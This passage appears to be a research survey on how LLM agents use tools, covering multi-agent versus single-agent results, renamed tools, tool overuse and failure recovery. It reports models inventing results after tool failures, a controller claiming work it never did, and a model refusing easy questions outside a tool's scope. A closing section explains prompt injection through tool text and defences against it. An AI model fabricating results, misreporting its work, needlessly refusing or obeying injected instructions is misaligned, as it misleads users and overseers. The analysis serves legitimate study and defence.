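A system with several models usually generates more text than a single model, and extra reasoning text tends to improve answers by itself. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by limiting the total number of reasoning tokens. They compared one call to a model with five arrangements of several calls to the same model. In one arrangement, a planner split the question into steps, and each step passed its result to the next. In another, two copies of the model answered and criticized each other. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and required several facts. The models had no tools. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four models and both question sets.

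| Reasoning tokens allowed | One call | Steps in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models can hardly reason. At every larger budget, a single call had the highest average, though debate nearly matched it at 10,000 tokens. The single call also tended to use fewer tokens than it was allowed, so the comparison didn't favor it.

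Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has in its context, and M the messages that the models in a larger system send each other. If the messages contain only what someone could derive from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. In practice, the sequential arrangement sometimes wandered away from the question, and in 23 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash it found the right answer during its reasoning and then dropped it from the final response.

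The theorem makes two assumptions that can fail in tool use. The first is that the single model makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, the sequential arrangement did better than the single call. The single call stayed ahead when they replaced only 30% or added irrelevant sentences. The second assumption is that all the information is in C from the start. An executor that searches the web reads pages that are not in the controller's context. A single model could search for the same pages, but it would have to keep them all in one context, and it would not make perfect use of that context.

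In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, giving every system the same tools, and proposed a rule of thumb for tasks with tools. The rule is that using several agents helps if a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and hurts if it solves more. It correctly predicted whether several agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but each comparison used only 20 tasks.

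In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on τ²-bench in about 7,950 simulated conversations. They compared a single model with a team of three copies of it. One copy planned and talked to the customer, another made the database calls, and the third advised on company policy. They capped the number of tokens the team could write based on how many the single model had used.

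The team scored 28 points lower than the single model on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the researchers' checks, and tied in the other. In two of those combinations, the single model had scored below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain from using a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single model, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The cap favored the team in one respect, because it didn't count input tokens. The single model read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and a team has to read much of the same material several times.

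However, the team had a serious design fault. Its planner never received the tools' schemas, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planner's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it in the full experiment. Some of the 28 points therefore come from a bad handover between the planner and the database agent, which a better design could avoid. The policy advisor also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, although preventing them was the main argument for having one.

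### Where several models have an advantage

All the agents in Yang and Shi's team ran on the same model, so dividing the work added no new ability and no cheaper model. ToolOrchestra, which used executors that differed in price and strength, did better than GPT-5 alone on a version of the same benchmark at a third of the cost. Ruan and colleagues got a similar result on GAIA. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a cheap model, as the executor, AOrchestra answered 67.9% of the questions correctly at 14 cents per question, compared with 53.9% at 19 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a ReAct loop.

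The evidence for specialists is weaker. ToolOrchestra's controller had access to two models trained for mathematics and hardly ever called them, even though HLE includes mathematics. A specialist that checks actions may be more useful. Yang and Shi cite a study in which a checker that compared actions with the conversation improved reliability on τ²-bench's airline tasks by 6 to 12 points.

Running calls in parallel mainly saves time. E3-Orch ran between 17% and 40% of its executor calls in parallel, depending on the benchmark, while the other systems in that comparison ran none. This helps only if the parts of the task are independent, as in comparing several companies. In a customer-service conversation, the next step usually depends on what the customer says.

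Giving executors separate contexts can help or hurt, depending on what the controller passes to them. Ruan and colleagues tested three ways of passing context to executors in AOrchestra, using 50 GAIA questions. The system answered 86% correctly when executors received only an instruction, 84% when they received the controller's entire history, and 96% when the controller selected what was relevant. Executors miss earlier findings when they get too little context and are distracted when they get too much. The best and worst results differ by only six questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the controller evidently has to select context well for dividing the work to be worthwhile.

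A stronger single agent can also remove the need for a controller. On 100 software-repair tasks, mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, solved 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2, while AOrchestra solved 76% with the same model as its executor. With Gemini 3 Flash, mini-SWE-agent solved 56% and AOrchestra 82%, so neither design is reliably better even on one kind of task.

AOrchestra's largest gains also came at a much higher cost. With Gemini 3 Flash throughout, it answered 80.0% of the GAIA questions correctly at 79 cents per question, while the same model in a ReAct loop answered 49.1% at 7 cents. The same money would buy eleven ReAct attempts. Ruan and colleagues report results for three attempts, in which ReAct found the right answer at least once for 66.1% of the questions, at about 21 cents per question. To score 66.1%, a system would also need a way to recognize which of the three answers is right.

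## What breaks when tools change, fail or are not needed

Most tests of tool use keep the tools fixed and working. In practice, developers rename arguments, merge or withdraw tools and rewrite descriptions, and services time out or return stale data. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) sorts changes to MCP servers into 11 kinds. Even a change that looks trivial to a programmer can break a model's calls. The damage depends partly on whether the model learned about the tool in training or from the prompt.

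### Renamed, merged and withdrawn tools

Shemla and colleagues, who removed the tool descriptions from the prompt, assume a fixed, mature set of tools. If a developer renamed a tool, their model would keep writing the old name until someone retrained it.

Many trained models also receive tool descriptions in their prompt, but they may still not use a tool's new name when it appears there. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) turned the household game ALFWorld into 13 tools, such as `Go` and `Take`, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to use them with reinforcement learning. They then renamed the tools and merged them into five. To walk to a countertop, the model now had to write `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`. It sometimes wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` instead, a hallucinated call that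 matches neither the old tools nor the new ones.

After GRPO training with one-line tool descriptions, the model completed only 2.7% of tasks with the merged tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model before training. Kim and colleagues also varied how much information the model received, in both training and testing. These results are for a variant of GRPO that evaluates single steps as well as whole attempts:

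| Information in the prompt | Calls in a valid format after the change (%) | Loss in tasks completed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One-line descriptions | 18.8 | 47.8 |
| The same, with a list of currently usable tools at each step | 24.9 | 45.2 |
| The same list, full descriptions and a note of what the model is carrying | 95.7 | 17.3 |

The list made little difference, so most of the improvement probably came from the full descriptions, which explain when each tool applies and how it works with the others. A model that trains with one line per tool can succeed by memorizing names, while training with fuller descriptions may teach it to read them. A GRPO model that received the extra information only during testing scored 22.5 points lower than one that had trained with it, even when both used the original tools.

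All these models learned by reward, so reward does not prevent the problem by itself, but it may reduce it. Lv and colleagues trained a second copy of their model by reward and made the same changes to its ticket-price tool as for the copy trained by imitation:

| Correct answers (%) | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A new name with the same meaning | 78.5 | 87.7 |
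| The old name with a "1" inserted | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| A random identifier as the name | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| The old name on a tool with a different purpose | 40.8 | 64.3 |

The copy trained by reward lost less accuracy every time. Both copies did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which tools depended on each other, even though the descriptions stated the new order.

A model that reads tool descriptions from its prompt should adapt more easily, because a developer only has to edit the description, as with Gorilla's documentation. But the model's original training still affects how it calls tools. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that small models often write plausible tool names that are missing from the prompt. It proposes renaming the tools to suit the model, which improved results by up to 17% and removed 80% of these errors.

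Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, left the model alone and repaired its calls. They took 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, renamed parameters, put outdated examples in the descriptions and added three similar tools. These changes made Qwen3.5-9B fail 45 requests that it had previously answered correctly. The repair worked as follows:

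1. Software checks whether the call names an available tool and has the required arguments in the right form.
2. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the available ones.
3. If the call is still invalid, the model receives a list of the errors and the current description, and writes a new call.

Asking the model again with a list of its errors raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% without breaking any correct calls, but used 47% more tokens. Asking again without the list raised accuracy only to about 61%, so the list evidently mattered. This kind of check can't catch a valid call that does the wrong thing. Of the 84 calls that were wrong after the tools changed, 11 had this problem.

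*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method with a similar limit. After interface changes, directing the model's attention to the current schema reduced wrong tool choices by about 15 points, but wrong argument values by less than one point. For example, if a tool switches from miles to kilometers, a model can fill in the right argument but still give the distance in miles.

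Systems with a controller often have other components that can go out of date. *TabAgent* (2026) tests a small trained component that shortlists tools. When tool names were replaced with synonyms, its score fell from 0.793 to 0.364 if the records of past use no longer matched the new names, but only to 0.792 if the records carried over. A permanent identifier for each tool would therefore prevent most of this drop. Removing half of the tools that a task didn't need raised the score to 0.846.

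Some systems also save written procedures, called skills, from tasks they completed successfully. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to maintain these skills as a large collection of simulated services changed over six versions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, agents completed 33.9% of tasks when the skills stayed frozen, 34.6% when the system rebuilt them for each version, and 36.8% when it edited them selectively and deactivated those whose tools no longer existed. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 39.6%, 39.0% and 40.8%. Selective editing did best with both models, but beat frozen skills by at most 2.9 percentage points.

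### Calls that the task does not need

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models call tools for school math questions they can already answer. Each model first attempted every question eight times without tools. Questions it got right at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. The models then attempted the questions again with tools available.

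| | Calls per easy question | Easy, no tools (%) | Easy, tools (%) | Hard, no tools (%) | Hard, tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 16.4 | 46.0 |
| Four models trained by reward to use tools | 1.42 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 18.3 | 29.1 |
| Six other open models | 0.86 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The call rates were hardly higher for hard questions (0.58, 1.57 and 0.93), so the models weren't reserving tools for problems they couldn't solve alone. The changes in accuracy are less certain, because the same no-tool attempts apparently served both to sort the questions and as the baseline. Luck in those attempts would exaggerate the loss on easy questions and the gain on hard ones. A second test, with 1,024 no-tool attempts per question, largely avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered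 correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, and tools tended to make it less accurate on them.

A tool can also lower a model's accuracy when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, with and without a related tool that couldn't answer them. For the question of which planet is closest to the Sun, for example, the tool looked up astronomical data. Across the six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available.

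| | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, tool available (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but often declined to answer. For example, it could identify an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and two were almost unaffected, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

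Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the prompt raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but such instructions also prevented some necessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* likewise reports that prompts discouraging tool calls also suppress them on hard tasks, where the model needs them.

Training can reduce tool calls more selectively. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model to prefer correct answers with few calls over those with many. Calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by 3%. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, a reward that accounted for the number of calls cut them by 66.7% without lowering accuracy. Rewards that encourage searching push models toward more calls.

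Systems that plan and carry out whole tasks also overuse tools. *SMART* (2025) tested two such systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, on 50 school math questions that need no tools. They used tools excessively even when told to call one only when necessary. A controller can also call its most expensive executor by default, as ToolOrchestra's did before training.

### When no available tool fits

A model without a suitable tool should sometimes do the work itself. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) separates tools a person could easily replace, such as a calculator for 1 + 1, from tools a person couldn't, such as a calculator for 45,465 × 5,487. In other cases, the model should say that it can't help or ask for a missing detail, and *When2Call* (2025) tests whether models do this. In the Berkeley leaderboard's test with only irrelevant tools, Zeng and colleagues found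 that leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%.

Standard training on successful examples can almost eliminate a model's refusals to answer when a tool fails. Lv and colleagues made a necessary tool fail permanently and provided no alternative. The original Qwen2.5 said it couldn't finish in 12.2% of cases, but after training on successful examples it did so in only 0.2%. It usually invented an answer as if the tool had worked. The version trained with rewards often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer. Its training had rewarded only correct answers to solvable problems, so it had never been rewarded for stopping.

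Adding examples of refusal to the imitation data raised the refusal rate to 99.2%. Other altered examples, such as those with new tool names or recoverable errors, left the rate at about 2%, so learning to recover from an error evidently doesn't teach a model when to give up.

The strongest models often behave better, although the evidence consists of selected cases. For one task, *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed a tool for checking whether disaster supplies were available and left only the tool for requesting them. The right response was to stop, because availability had to be checked before making a request. In the cases described, Claude Opus 4.7 named a missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed, and GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash invented results without making any calls. HuggingGPT's controller made a similar mistake when it told a user it had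 dubbed a video, although none of its executors could do so.

### Errors, empty results and plausible false ones

A tool can fail with an error message or return a wrong result that looks normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two on 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, including file management, trading and travel booking. Six models made 1,920 attempts in all. In most attempts, software caused a single fault and then let later calls work normally.

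To create plausible wrong values, the software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. These faults changed only what the model read, and the simulated service stayed correct. An outdated value from a cache would look much the same to a model.

| Fault | Model treated the result as a problem (%) | Same final state as a run without faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
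| None | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Tool missing | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

The models missed about four in ten of the wrong values. Some of these may have been impossible to spot, since a share price that is 20% too high can still be believable. But others, such as a fuel level greater than the tank's capacity, contradicted something the model had already read.

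The last column needs careful reading because a model often reaches a different final state even when every tool works. Two runs with working tools ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and the missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered this rate. Wrong values look almost harmless by this measure because it covers only what the model did to the service, not what it told the user. For example, a model that reads a wrong balance and reports it misinforms the user without changing the account.

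Two obvious remedies didn't work. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, which had no measurable effect.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise finds that whether a tool signals its failure explains almost all the variation in how models respond. Tool developers can therefore help by reporting failures openly. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), both Anthropic's format and MCP have a field that marks a result as an error but leave recovery to the application that runs the calls. A service that returns an empty list when its database is down does not use that field.

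*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that recovery is also unreliable. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a fault, and in 6% to 26% they confidently stated a result they had never obtained. They invented answers most often when a tool returned partial data, in up to 38% of runs, but usually reported the failure honestly when a tool denied the request outright. Adding a second model that compared the agent's statements with the tool outputs and told the agent what to correct improved recovery and reduced invention. This checking is one job that seems well suited to a separate executor.

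Training on a fixed set of tools can make recovery worse. Lv and colleagues made one tool return an error while another could still do the job, and scored how quickly the model stopped repeating the failed call. A score of 1 means that it changed course at once. Averaged over three tools, the score was 0.57 before training, 0.08 after imitation and 0.37 after training by reward. The trained models still gave more correct answers, since they were much better at the tasks to begin with:

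| Correct answers, average over three tools (%) | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| One tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| One tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |

The model trained by imitation, which had seen only successful calls, got no more help from an explicit error message than from an empty result. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) suggests that practice can help. A model that practiced trying out tools in training called unfamiliar ones more successfully than a model trained only on ideal solutions.

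### How small error rates add up

If each call succeeds 95% of the time and a task needs 20 calls, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

if the failures are independent. If the model repairs half of its failures, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the chance rises to

0.975²⁰ = 0.60

To finish 90% of such tasks, the model would have to repair about nine failures in ten.

A model must notice a failure before it can fix it. If open errors and plausible wrong values were equally common, Kraishan's models would notice about 75% of these failures. To repair half of all failures, they would have to fix two thirds of the ones they noticed.

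Real failures are rarely independent. If nobody catches a wrong customer number, it can ruin every later call and make a long task harder than the formula predicts. Other errors are harmless, such as opening the wrong file before the right one.

Current scores on long tasks fall in the range the formula gives for good but imperfect calls. In Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, a model talks to a simulated user, finds tools in a large collection and changes records in services from 42 fields. Some of the tools overlap, and some have inaccurate descriptions.

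| | Tasks completed (%) | Needed tools found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.3 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.7 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 76.9 |

A score of 42.3% is what we would expect if each task took 20 independent calls and each call succeeded about 96% of the time. The scoring was lenient, because a task counted as complete if the model made all the required changes, even if it also made changes nobody had asked for. But the test didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

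GPT-5.5 scored more than 10 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. To find out where tasks went wrong, Qiao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 only the relevant, current tools. This improved its results, but also giving it the right sequence of tools brought no further gain. The remaining failures therefore came less from planning than from carrying out the calls, where checking and repair could help.

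A manager that searched for both tools and written skills during the task also helped. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it completed an average of 39.0% of tasks across the six versions, against 36.4% for the best rival method of maintaining skills. HuggingGPT lost requests at successive stages, much as a single model loses them over successive calls.

### Instructions hidden in tool text

A web page or email returned by a tool, or a tool description written by an unknown developer, may contain instructions meant for any model that reads it. Researchers call this prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the outside text in the same stream of tokens. Developers can train it to give the user's words more authority, but the format doesn't enforce this.

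The ability that lets a model adapt to new tools also exposes it to deceptive tool results. In one of Lv and colleagues' tests, models received an error message marking a tool as obsolete and naming a replacement. The untrained model and the one trained by reward usually switched promptly, but the model trained by imitation often carried on as though the first call had worked. A model that follows genuine corrections in tool results could also follow deceptive ones, and it may be unable to tell them apart from the text alone.

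The three approaches differ in which text can reach the model. A model that learned its tools in training and reads no descriptions can't be affected by a hostile description, but a hostile result can still affect it. A model that relies on its prompt is exposed to both. With MCP, the descriptions come from many developers, who can change them after a user has approved the tool. In an orchestrated system, an executor may read a hostile page and repeat the page's instructions in its report to the controller. But the system can deny that executor permission to send messages or delete files, since it doesn't need either to read web pages.

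A fair test of any defense measures both how often hidden instructions still take effect and how often ordinary tasks still succeed. A model that ignored all tool results would be safe from instructions hidden in them, but it would fail tasks that depend on those results. The experiments on accidental faults give reason to doubt the simplest defenses. Kraishan's instruction to check every result didn't help, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues' software can't reject a valid call with the wrong recipient. Neither experiment involved an attacker, who would look for whatever a check misses.

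Limits outside the model don't depend on its judgment. Software can withhold permissions that a task doesn't need and require the user's approval before a payment or a deletion. These limits reduce the harm a deceived model can do, but they also cause some interruptions and prevent the model from finishing some tasks alone.

### Failures, signs and remedies

An asterisk marks an entry that follows from how the approach works and has no direct test behind it here.

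| Failure | Knowledge in the weights | Knowledge in the prompt | Controller with executors | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tool | Can do worse than before training | Often writes invalid calls | Records and skills go out of date | Old or invented names | Varied training; checking calls against the schema |
| Unneeded call | Calls often, even on easy questions | May decline questions outside the tool's scope | Overuses tools or strong executors | Same call rate on easy and hard tasks | Training that favors fewer calls |
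| No suitable tool | Rarely refuses | Depends on the model | May claim work that nobody did | An answer with no result behind it | Examples of refusal |
| Bad result | Repeats the failed call | Misses many plausible wrong values | A checking model helps | Claims that don't match tool outputs | Open error reports; separate checks |
| Long task | Errors add up* | At most 42.3% on Δτ-Bench | A manager adds a few points | Success falls as calls increase | Repair after each call |
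| Hostile text | Exposed to results* | Exposed to descriptions and results* | Instructions can spread between models* | Calls unrelated to the request* | Few permissions; user approval* |
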